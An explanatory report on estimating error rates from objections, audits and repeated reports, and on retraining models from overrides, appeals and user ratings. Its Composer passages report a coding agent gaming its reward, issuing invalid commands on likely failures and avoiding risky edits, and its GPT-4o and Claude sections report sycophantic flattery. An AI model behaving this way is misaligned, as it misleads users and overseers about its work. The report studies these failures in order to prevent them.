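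An uncorrected error that benefits one person can harm others. If a bank mistakenly waives a customer's $10 fee, the bank loses the money. If an assessor undervalues an office tower, other taxpayers pay more, including homeowners in areas where few people appeal.

Efforts to prevent favorable errors can cause adverse ones. Bergh and Rosenbaum argue that some states have reduced their SNAP error rates partly by making it harder for eligible families to get benefits. AEI supports the new penalties, arguing that reducing overpayments will spare families from repaying money later. Both effects are possible, so a state needs to count both. Suppose new paperwork prevents 400 overpayments of $60 a month but causes 100 eligible families to lose benefits of $190 a month. The state would avoid $24,000 a month in overpayments but withhold $19,000 a month from eligible families. Its payment error rate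 would improve, because the families who lost their benefits would no longer be in the sample.

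## Estimating error rates from incomplete reports

Estimating an error rate from a count of objections requires extra information, and the most useful kind comes from checking cases that nobody objected to. The size of each user group, repeated reports of the same incident, or a second list of errors can also help.

### Adding a random audit of cases without objections

Take the health insurer with 100,000 denials and 1,500 objections. Reviewers read all 1,500 cases and find that 600 of the denials (40%) were wrong. They then draw 1,000 of the other 98,500 denials at random and find that 95 (9.5%) were wrong. As with overrides, the estimate weights each result by the number of cases it represents:

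**estimated errors = cases with objections × share wrong + cases without objections × share wrong in the sample**

The estimate is 600 + 9,358 = 9,958 wrongful denials, or 10% of the total. Only the second term comes from a sample, which gives the estimate a 95% margin of error of about ±1.8 percentage points.

The weights matter a lot because objections make up 60% of the reviewed cases but only 1.5% of all denials. If the insurer pooled the 2,500 reviewed cases without weighting them, it would get 695 errors, a rate of 28%.

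With the right weights, even very unrepresentative objections don't bias the estimate. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) makes a similar point about sorting posts into bins with a classifier and having people review a random sample from each bin. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Reviewing the objections adds little precision in the insurer's case because they cover only 6% of the errors. Such reports help more when they cover a larger share. In *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta, 64 of whom had a recurrence that hospitals had reported and checkers had confirmed. Staff then read the records of 200 randomly chosen patients and found 31 recurrences, 19 of which were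 not among the 64. The sample therefore had 19 recurrences among 188 patients without a known recurrence. Applying that rate to all 965 such patients gives about 97.5 recurrences, and adding the 64 gives an estimate of 161.5, with a 95% interval from 130 to 204. The random sample alone would have given an interval from 118 to 210.

The formula assumes that reviewers recognize an error when they see one. In the Atlanta study, reviewers judged that three patients in the random sample had had no recurrence, although checkers had earlier confirmed a recurrence in each. If the insurer's reviewers miss subtle errors, its estimate will be too low however many cases they read.

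The insurer should also draw its sample after the deadline for appeals, because a patient who gets a call from an auditor might decide to appeal. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) gives the equivalent advice for combining voluntary disease testing with a random sample, because people who know they are in the sample may change their minds about volunteering.

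Without an audit, confirmed errors give only a minimum error rate, though this can be enough to disprove a company's claim. In an invented example from *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a platform aims for at most 3% of its removals to be wrong. It removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals (4.7%) on appeal. The platform has missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversed removals were correct. If it had reversed only 2%, it would need to audit a sample to find out whether it had met the target.

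### Comparing a group's share of reports with its share of users

People outside an organization usually can't audit its decisions. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose a test that looks for groups a system harms more often than average. The test needs only a stream of reports and the makeup of the user population.

Suppose a group makes up 20% of a lender's applicants but files 35% of the reports about the lender's model. Its members file 1.75 times as many reports per person as the average applicant. They may suffer more errors or be more inclined to file reports. To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed. The count includes false reports, so the ratio can exceed 1.

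For any group, reports per person equal harms per person multiplied by the report-to-incidence ratio. Dividing the group's figures by the average for all users gives

**share of reports / share of users = relative risk × (group's report-to-incidence ratio / average ratio)**

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If the left side is at least β, and the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, then

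**relative risk ≥ β / b**

With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, so the model harms the group at least 40% more often than average. The relative risk doesn't measure the overall error rate, because each group's share of reports would stay the same if errors doubled for everyone.

#### Testing after every report

Reports arrive one at a time, and waiting a year to analyze them would let the harm continue. But repeating an ordinary significance test after every report adds another chance of a false alarm each time, and will almost certainly produce one if it goes on long enough. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

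In one version of the test, each group has an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the next report will come from that group. The odds would be fair if the group's share of reports were exactly β times its share of users. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on false alarms across all of them, the test flags a group once its gambler has $290. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $290 is at most 1 in 290, however long the gambler plays, so the chance of a false alarm in any of the 29 groups is at most 10%.

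Dai and colleagues ran this test on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people by age and sex and set β at 2. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Later studies established that both groups have a higher risk. However, Dai and colleagues knew in advance which side effect to examine. In 2021, somebody would first have had to suspect myocarditis, though doctors were already publishing individual cases early that year.

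They also tried the method on 2019 mortgage applications to three large US lenders. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income. Nobody had filed reports about these decisions, so they simulated three patterns of reporting and ran each one 100 times. The table gives average results for the betting test:

| Who reports a refusal | Reports before the first alarm (β = 1.2) | Reports before the first alarm (β = 1.8) | Relative risk of the flagged group (β = 1.8) | Highest report-to-incidence ratio, relative to average |
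|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 16,425 | 1.98 | 1.4 |
| Everyone | 519 | 9,977 | 1.89 | 2.3 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 4,629 | 1.76 | 2.7 |

The test found groups with a high relative risk under all three patterns. But raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the test 11 to 26 times slower, so a cautious administrator might need more reports than a small lender would ever receive.

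#### What goes wrong if b is wrong

If b is too low, the test can correctly show that a group files more than its share of reports but still lead to a false conclusion about harm. In the bank example, the fraud model made 500 errors in each of two equally large groups. Group A filed 100 complaints and Group B filed 20, so Group A had 50% of the customers and 83% of the complaints, a ratio of 1.67. With b = 1.25, the bank would conclude that Group A suffers errors at least 33% more often than average, even though both groups have the same error rate. The correct value of b is 1.67, which gives a relative risk of at least 1.

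The mortgage simulations had the same weakness. Dai and colleagues wanted to find groups with a relative risk of at least 1.2, so setting β at 1.8 meant assuming that b was at most 1.5. This was true for only one of the three patterns (see the last column of the table). The betting test still flagged badly affected groups, but in the third pattern with β = 1.6, a faster test flagged groups whose relative risk averaged only 1.05.

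The test can also miss a group that reports too little, so the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that a system treats everyone equally. With β = 1.75, the test would not have flagged the majority-Black ZIP codes in the Platinum fraud case, where residents filed 1.42 times as many complaints as average but were 2.85 times as likely to be victims.

### Aggregated individual reporting

Most AI systems have no public database of reports to test. Dai and colleagues want to create such databases through "aggregated individual reporting". People affected by a particular system would report their bad experiences, and an administrator would combine the reports over time. Certain patterns would lead to action, such as an investigation or a return to an earlier version of the model. The administrator could be the developer, an organization that uses the system, or an outside body.

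In a 2025 workshop paper, Dai and colleagues focused on two unsolved problems: how to reward useful reports and how to draw reliable conclusions from people who chose to report. The June 2026 version of the proposal is more practical. For example, it gives administrators three ways to deal with differences in reporting. They can use the reports as they are, assume a limit on the differences (such as b), or gather outside information, for instance by verifying some reports.

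The 2026 version also describes working examples. One hospital system collects clinicians' comments about an AI tool that writes up appointments, then groups similar comments to find errors that could endanger patients. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the reported videos, and that people who didn't speak English were worst affected.

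Dai and colleagues acknowledge that organized campaigns could flood such a system with misleading reports and that a developer could ignore the results. YouTube never disclosed whether it changed its algorithm because of Mozilla's study.

### Using repeated reports of the same incident

New Yorkers can report a fallen tree or a broken sidewalk through 311, the city's non-emergency service line. The city doesn't know when a tree fell, and it never hears about some fallen trees. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Zhi Liu, Uma Bhandaram and Nikhil Garg estimate how long residents take to report a problem, using only the reports.

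The first report about a tree establishes that the problem exists. Liu and colleagues then count further reports from other people until an inspector arrives or 100 days have passed:

**reporting rate = further reports / days of observation after the first report**

Suppose the city observes 20 fallen trees for a combined 100 days after their first reports and receives 25 more reports. The rate is 0.25 reports per tree per day, or one every four days. If people report independently and at a steady rate, the average wait before the first report is also four days. The count excludes first reports because trees that nobody reports never enter the data, so including them would make residents look quicker to report than they are.

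Liu and colleagues applied this to 223,416 requests about street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020. The table gives estimated average delays for average-sized trees. Each row compares trees in the same condition and at the same risk level, but these differ from row to row:

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
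| Roots, sewer or sidewalk | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Residents generally reported faster in areas that were denser, richer and whiter, and in those with more college graduates. The number of reported incidents per tree would have given a different impression, because it was slightly lower where residents reported faster.

Liu and colleagues checked their method using Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit on August 4, 2020. Because they knew roughly when the damage had happened, they could compare actual delays with their estimates. They sorted incidents into 30 groups by estimated delay, and the correlation between the groups' average actual and estimated delays was 0.88. For individual incidents the correlation was only 0.20, so the method is much better at comparing types of incident or neighborhoods than at estimating when a particular tree fell.

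To estimate the number of unreported problems from reporting delays, the city also needs to know how long the problems last. The estimated delays for hazards imply that if neighbors cleared every fallen branch after three days, about 26% of branches in Manhattan and 50% in Queens would be gone before anyone reported them. The city could then double its count of reported branches in Queens to estimate the true number.

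A company might be able to use repeat reports to estimate how long the first report of a model error took, provided that many people come across the error separately, which is not the case with a blocked card. If a navigation app's model wrongly marks a bridge as closed, for example, hundreds of drivers may notice. The method fails if people influence each other. Drivers who assume somebody else has already reported the bridge will send fewer repeat reports, and the company will overestimate how long the first one took.

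### Capture-recapture with two lists of errors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used the same idea since 1992 to estimate how many defects their inspectors missed. If one list has n₁ errors, another has n₂, and m errors are on both, the estimated total is

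**N = n₁·n₂ / m**

Suppose a platform learns of 200 wrongful removals from appeals and 150 from its own staff, with 30 on both lists. The staff found 30 of the 200 appealed errors, or 15%. If they found 15% of all of them, there must be 150/0.15 = 1,000 errors in total. The two lists contain 320 different errors, so 680 are on neither.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an error on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the other. Obvious errors tend to break this assumption, because users are more likely to appeal them and staff are more likely to notice them. Suppose the 1,000 errors look like this:

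| Type of error | Total | Appeals list | Staff list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 200 | 120 | 100 | 60 |
| Subtle | 800 | 80 | 50 | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 65 |

The lists are as long as before, but the overlap has risen from 30 to 65, so the estimate falls to 200 × 150/65 = 462, less than half the true number. As *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) explains, this can happen even if neither list influences the other. Estimating each type of error separately would give the right answers, 200 and 800, but the platform would need a consistent way to tell which errors were subtle.

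The estimate will also be too low if cases are added to one list because they appear on the other. For example, when staff investigate a removal because the user appealed, the overlap between the lists grows. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a database of aviation accidents, had to abandon a plan to use capture-recapture because the database already included both of the lists it was going to be compared with.

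Dependence between the lists can also make the estimate too high. If staff restore a post as soon as they notice a mistake, the user has no reason to appeal, so fewer errors appear on both lists. With only 10 errors on both, the estimate would be 3,000.

Researchers can't tell from two lists alone whether the lists are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three. Researchers who know that two of their lists are closely linked can also merge them. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* merged two sets of official death records before comparing them with church records.

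False reports cause a separate problem. They lengthen one list without adding to the overlap, which inflates the estimate. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this effect using the code of a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They compared a simple text search with a complete index of where each part of the code used another. About 82% of the search results were correct, so the capture-recapture estimate was 1.22 times the true number (1/0.82). A platform should therefore confirm the errors on both lists before calculating the estimate.

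The estimate is unstable when few cases appear on both lists. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) compared reports at 14 Dutch hospitals with a review of 5,375 patient records, which found 498 injuries caused by medical care. Staff had reported ten of these injuries, and patients or their relatives had complained or filed claims about nine. Only one was on both lists. Capture-recapture would give 10 × 9/1 = 90 injuries, less than a fifth of the number the reviewers found. A second match would have cut the estimate to 45, and no matches would have made it infinite.

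Agarwal and colleagues reject capture-recapture for combining appeals with audits of content moderation, calling the estimate "unstable to the point of uselessness". Making the second list a random sample removes much of the dependence between the lists, because each case has the same chance of selection. But reviewers may still recognize obvious errors more often than subtle ones. Even when the assumptions hold, capture-recapture wastes information. On the Atlanta cancer data, a version adjusted for small samples gave an interval of 120 to 263, while the weighted approach used by Doerfler and colleagues gave 130 to 204.

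### Choosing a method by its assumptions

| Method | What it estimates | Main assumption | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed objections plus a random audit | The error rate | Reviewers recognize errors | Have several people review the same cases |
| A group's share of reports | A minimum for the group's relative risk | The group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average | Compare with audited error rates for each group |
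| Repeated reports | How quickly people report | People report independently and at a steady rate | Use incidents with a known start, such as storm damage |
| Capture-recapture | The total number of errors | The lists are independent and contain only real errors | Confirm the entries and add a third list |

An organization with access to its own decisions should usually choose the random audit, because it can draw the sample itself and doesn't have to guess who reports. The other methods are mainly for outsiders, or for incidents such as fallen trees that leave no record until somebody reports them.

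An audit can also make the sequential test more reliable. If the bank audited both groups of customers once a year, it would learn that their error rates were equal and that Group A's report-to-incidence ratio was 1.67 times the average. It could then set b to match and use complaints to look for new problems between audits. It would need to update b whenever it changed the complaint form, since an easier form might encourage one group to complain more than the other.

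## Retraining models on overrides, appeals and user feedback

Organizations also use overrides, appeals and user ratings to retrain the model that people objected to. Retraining requires an answer for each past case, called a retraining label, and this feedback is a cheap source of labels. If an organization misreads an objection, the next model learns the mistake.

### From an objection to a new model

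Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its Tab model on user responses several times a day. The model suggests the next change to a program, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. In a simplified version of the method that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer accepts a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1−p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore learns to show nothing when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. Releasing a new version and collecting responses takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

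A version of Cursor's model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected far fewer. But Cursor gets no responses to the suggestions that the model now withholds, so programmers can't show that it was wrong to withhold one by accepting it.

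Losing a useful drug warning can do much more harm than losing a code suggestion, which a programmer can replace with a few keystrokes. VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) describes a model at Vanderbilt's medical center that was trained on two years of clinicians' responses to predict when they would dismiss an alert. The researchers used it to generate suggested changes to the alert rules. Staff can reject a bad suggestion, which matters because clinicians also dismiss sound alerts. In the outpatient study of medication alerts, reviewers judged only 12% of the overrides of kidney-related alerts appropriate, so hiding the ones clinicians dismissed would mostly have hidden warnings that deserved a response.

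*The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and van de Garde, 2024) reviews research on using AI to reduce these alerts. The included studies reported fewer inappropriate alerts, but none reported testing on data from elsewhere (external validation).

### Three ways to mislabel a case

The insurer with 100,000 denials, 10,000 of them wrong, received 1,500 objections, of which 600 were justified. It could turn these into labels in several ways:

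| Labeling rule | Cases used | Wrong labels | Share labeled wrongful (true share: 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore objections and count every denial as correct | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0% |
| Count every objection as a correction and silence as agreement | 100,000 | 10,300 | 1.5% |
| Count only justified objections as corrections and silence as agreement | 100,000 | 9,400 | 0.6% |
| Use only the cases with objections, after review | 1,500 | 0 | 40% |

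If the insurer treated every objection as a correction, it would fix 600 wrong labels but make 900 correct ones wrong, leaving more errors than if it had ignored the objections. The same mistake is easy to make with overrides, since many are inappropriate and even an appropriate one doesn't prove that the alert was wrong.

Treating silence as agreement causes the other 9,400 wrong labels. Some methods for training language models make the same assumption. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) counts a draft that the user leaves alone as an "empty edit" with a cost of zero, the best possible score. A bad email therefore gets the best score if the user is too busy to fix it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code completion tool that treats silence as rejection. If the programmer doesn't press Tab within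 10 seconds, the tool records a rejection, even if the programmer was still reading the suggestion or was away from the computer.

Data with wrong labels can still be useful. In the insurance example, people object to 6% of wrongful denials and 1% of correct ones. If a type of denial is wrong with probability e, its chance of drawing an objection is 1% + 5% × e. A model trained to predict objections would therefore rank the denials correctly from least to most doubtful, but it would give even a certain error a score of only 6%. The insurer could correct the scale with an audit.

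The order is right only if people are equally likely to object to every kind of error. The bank's customers reported 20% of wrongly blocked cards but 4% of wrongly blocked transfers. A model trained on those complaints would rate card blocks as more likely to be wrong than transfer blocks, even if both were wrong equally often.

Training only on appealed cases avoids having to guess whether unappealed decisions were correct. But appealed cases differ from the rest, so the training set can be biased even if every label is correct. A model trained on the appealed skilled-nursing denials, 95% of which insurers reversed, could learn to approve almost everyone. It would also learn nothing about wrongful approvals, because nobody appeals those.

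Leaving cases out of retraining can also teach a model to produce more of them. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor retrains Composer, its coding agent, on users' responses as often as every five hours. Composer reads files and runs programs by issuing commands in a set format. Cursor originally discarded cases with an invalid command, so these could never receive a negative reward. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It stopped doing this when Cursor began counting those cases as failures.

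### When a correct edit is a bad label

A doctor's edit can be correct for the patient but unsuitable for training a model. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied clinicians' edits to notes drafted by software from Abridge, a company where all the researchers have worked. From a set of 30,000 patient encounters, they estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input didn't support. For example, a doctor might add a laboratory result that the model never received. A model trained to write such notes from the same input may learn to make up laboratory results.

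Real edits weren't publicly available, so Jeong and colleagues simulated some. Three small language models drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital stays, and a larger model, GPT-5.5, edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written. The researchers then trained the small models on the edited drafts.

Training on all the edits made the summaries more like the clinicians' own. For one model, Qwen, a score for matching clinical terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. But its score for factual accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5, which a developer who checked only the resemblance to clinicians' notes would have missed.

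When Jeong and colleagues removed the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement, with little or no loss of accuracy. In a small check by nurse practitioners, the original model's summaries were better supported by the records in 8 of 10 hospital stays than those of the model trained on all edits. The summaries of the model trained on the filtered edits were at least as well supported as the original's in 9 of 10.

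The filter was itself a language model. In one comparison, it agreed with clinicians about whether the records supported an edit in 78% of cases. Real edits may also be messier than simulated ones, so the method still needs testing in a working hospital.

A model can also learn from an edit by assuming only that the edited version is better than the draft. Misra and colleagues compare this method with training the model to copy the edited version and with training it to reduce the amount of editing. Each method has different weaknesses. For example, copying works badly if users stop editing as soon as a draft is good enough, but the assumption that the edit improved the draft can still hold. In tests with simulated users only, choosing between models trained in these different ways generally worked better than relying on one.

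### Altitude's five types of override

In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for sorting clinicians' overrides before a model learns from them. They developed it at the healthcare company Altitude while working on a live clinical system. Their main example is a recommendation to start an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital stays for heart failure.

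| Type of override | Why the clinician overrides | What the update should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | They know something the record doesn't, such as that the patient skips their pills | The information the model receives |
| Judgment | They have the same information and disagree | The recommendation |
| Workflow | They agree but have no time to act today | Nothing |
| Protocol | A clinic rule requires something else | The rules the model knows about |
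| Capability | They lack the skill or confidence to follow the advice | The estimate of the clinician's skill, and perhaps the support they get |

An experienced doctor might reject a recommended drug because the patient's potassium is too high, while a new nurse practitioner might refer the patient to a cardiologist because the nurse has never started anyone on it. The log would record both as overrides. The software has to infer the type of override from what the clinician did instead, the clinician's past overrides, how colleagues responded, and any reason the clinician gave.

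The framework then uses preference learning, which developers also use to train chatbots on people's choices between two answers. The model assigns a value to each action. The chance that a clinician prefers an alternative a′ to the recommendation r is

**P(a′ preferred to r) = σ(β × [value of a′ − value of r])**

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The larger β is, the more reliably the clinician chooses the more valuable action. Singh and colleagues make β depend on κ, the clinician's capability for that kind of decision, from 0 to 1:

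**β = β₀ + β₁·κ**

They also use β to weight each response in training, so that a skilled clinician's override changes the model more than a novice's.

The weighting is meant to prevent "suppression bias", in which a model unlearns correct but difficult advice. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians override the drug recommendation because they aren't confident about starting it. If every response counts equally in retraining, the model will learn to treat the drug as a poor choice and begin recommending referral to a cardiologist instead.

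Singh and colleagues report no validation of the framework. They say that tests are underway, and their practical experience comes from a single deployment.

### How the weights decide the answer

A simplified vote shows why validation matters. Suppose the 35 clinicians who override each have a capability of 0.2, the 15 who accept each have 0.9, and each response has a weight of β₀ plus the clinician's capability.

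| β₀ | Total weight of overrides | Total weight of acceptances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35 × 0.3 = 10.5 | 15 × 1.0 = 15 | The model keeps the advice |
| 0.325 | 35 × 0.525 = 18.4 | 15 × 1.225 = 18.4 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 35 × 0.7 = 24.5 | 15 × 1.4 = 21 | The model drops the advice |

The clinicians and their responses are the same in every row. Singh and colleagues require β₀ and β₁ to be positive but don't specify their values, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee protection from suppression bias.

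The result also depends on the capability estimates. Singh and colleagues describe a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without really evaluating them. If seven of the 15 accepters were like that, with a capability of 0.2, the acceptances would have a total weight of 8 × 1.0 + 7 × 0.3 = 10.1 even with β₀ at 0.1, and the overrides would narrowly outweigh them.

The framework estimates a clinician's capability partly by how well the current model predicts their responses, so a clinician who rightly rejects bad advice may look unskilled and count for less in the next update. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and propose rejecting any new model whose preferred actions are associated with worse patient outcomes. This requires careful analysis, because patients who get different treatments may have differed to begin with. They also warn that if the most skilled clinicians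 share a bad habit, weighting by capability will reinforce it.

### Advice that nobody sees anymore

Once a model stops giving a piece of advice, clinicians can't accept or override it, so their responses can no longer show that the advice was right. Singh and colleagues call this the "no-self-correction problem".

Suppose a system recommends a cardiology referral for 100 patients whom it can't tell apart, and clinicians correctly accept it for ten and override it for the other 90. If the system shows only advice with at least a 25% chance of acceptance, it will stop recommending referrals for this group after retraining. The 90 overrides will disappear from the log, which will look like progress, but the ten correct referrals will be lost too. Some of those ten patients may get worse, and the record won't connect this to the missing recommendation.

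Similarly, Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask the user a question instead of attempting a risky edit. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor's staff noticed and changed the reward only because they were tracking how often the model made edits as well as how users responded to them.

### Retraining on outcomes the model helped cause

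A hospital could retrain its model on patient outcomes instead of overrides, but the model may have influenced those outcomes, because clinicians acted on its predictions.

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates an extreme case using records of 31,269 intensive care stays in Boston. In the simulation, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die. The doctor trusts the prediction and switches the patient from treatment to palliative care, and the patient dies. The patient's record now matches the prediction, and the next model is trained on it.

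Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die even with treatment. The model flags 80 of them, along with 180 of the 900 who would survive. If doctors follow every prediction and all the flagged patients die, all 260 warnings will look correct, although 180 were wrong.

In the simulations, the false positive rate rose with repeated updates when clinicians fully trusted the model. In one, the AUC still stayed stable, because a model can rank patients as well as before while predicting death for more of them. A model that was never updated did better than one updated on the contaminated records but worse than one updated on clean records.

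Overrides can slow this process. In simulations reported in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), the false positive rate generally rose more slowly when clinicians sometimes relied on their own judgment. The paper also compares two models. One had a 20% false positive rate, but half of its false alarms did not corrupt labels. The other had a 10% rate, and all of its false alarms corrupted labels. The model with the 20% rate deteriorated less, although both started with about the same number of corrupted labels.

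Finding the corrupted labels afterward is hard. The 2022 paper tested several automatic methods, and on a credit dataset none did better than chance. In the hospital data, the best remedy was to leave out every new case in which the model had predicted death, whether or not the prediction was right.

These are worst-case simulations, in which a wrong prediction usually or always becomes the recorded outcome. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) suggests a smaller problem of a different kind at a real hospital. It examines CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. A correct warning can lead staff to prevent the deterioration, which makes the warning look like a false alarm. The researchers followed 100 consecutive alerts, using surveys and patients' charts,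 and used the results to simulate retraining. Each retraining lowered AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over time. Leaving out patients who had an alert but didn't deteriorate may help.

*Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* explains the problem more generally. Suppose a score estimates a group of patients' risk at 40%, and extra care cuts it to 10%. A new model trained on these patients will estimate their risk at 10%. If it replaces the old score, staff may stop giving the extra care, and the risk would then go back up to 40%.

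### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

Chatbot users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This feedback is the easiest to collect, but it is probably also among the easiest to misread. For example, a user who asks whether to quit a job may like an answer because it agrees with them.

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to train the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains a model by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Changes to the chatbot's memory and the use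 of fresher data may also have contributed to the problem, so the ratings weren't necessarily the main cause.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The new model did well on standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off.

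The trial was a weak check on the training because both relied on users' approval. OpenAI says such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well in the trial too. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before release and let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even if its metrics are good.

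OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users get tired of, but people can remain satisfied with a false belief for years.

Research on other chatbots suggests the problem isn't specific to OpenAI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often because Claude validated what the user already believed. Users tended to give favorable ratings to conversations with more potential for such distortion, so training on those ratings could make these conversations more common.

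Developers can also look for feedback in users' follow-up messages, such as a complaint that the answer missed the point. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) tried this on two public collections of conversations, and training on the feedback gave mixed results. Positive feedback was associated with poorly written prompts, and one user praised a model for breaking its own safety rules.

### Safeguards for retraining

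Before training on these labels, an organization should have reviewers judge a sample of cases, including some without objections. It can then replace yes-or-no labels with probabilities. If reviewers find that 40% of objections are justified and 9.5% of unchallenged denials are wrong, the insurer can label each unreviewed objection 0.4 instead of 1, and each unchallenged denial 0.095 instead of 0. These labels match the overall error rate but give little information about which individual denials were wrong, so the insurer should calculate separate figures for different types of case and groups of people.

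Next, it should record why people object, because many objections call for something other than retraining. If a patient wins an appeal by sending in a missing document, the insurer may need to request that document earlier. Singh and colleagues recommend limiting the form to one or two clicks and recording what the clinician did instead. Reviewers should still check the stated reasons in their sample.

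Users' agreement with a model also needs checking. Adam and colleagues (2022) suggest asking clinicians, for a small random share of patients, for their opinion just before and just after they see a prediction. If a clinician changes their mind to match the model, their acceptance is weak evidence that the model was right.

The organization should also set aside some randomly audited cases for testing and never train on them. Even a small test set is useful if the old and new models are compared on the same cases. Suppose they disagree on 80 of 1,000 cases, with the new model right on 50 and the old one right on 30, so the new model makes 20 fewer errors. If the two were equally good, the standard deviation of that difference would be about √80, or 9, so a gap of 20 is unlikely to be due to chance. The test should also count the correct advice that the new model no longer gives, since no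 user will report it missing.

Finally, the system should continue to show some suppressed advice where that is safe. If a suppressed alert would have applied to 5,000 patients a year, showing it for a random 2% would produce about 100 responses for reviewers to check. In a 2020 paper, Adam and colleagues doubt that clinics would accept randomized decisions, because doctors may lose trust in a system that treats two similar patients differently. Telling doctors in advance that some alerts are part of a test would help. The hospital can show potentially harmful advice, such as a recommendation to stop a drug, to a panel of specialists reviewing past records instead of to the treating clinician.
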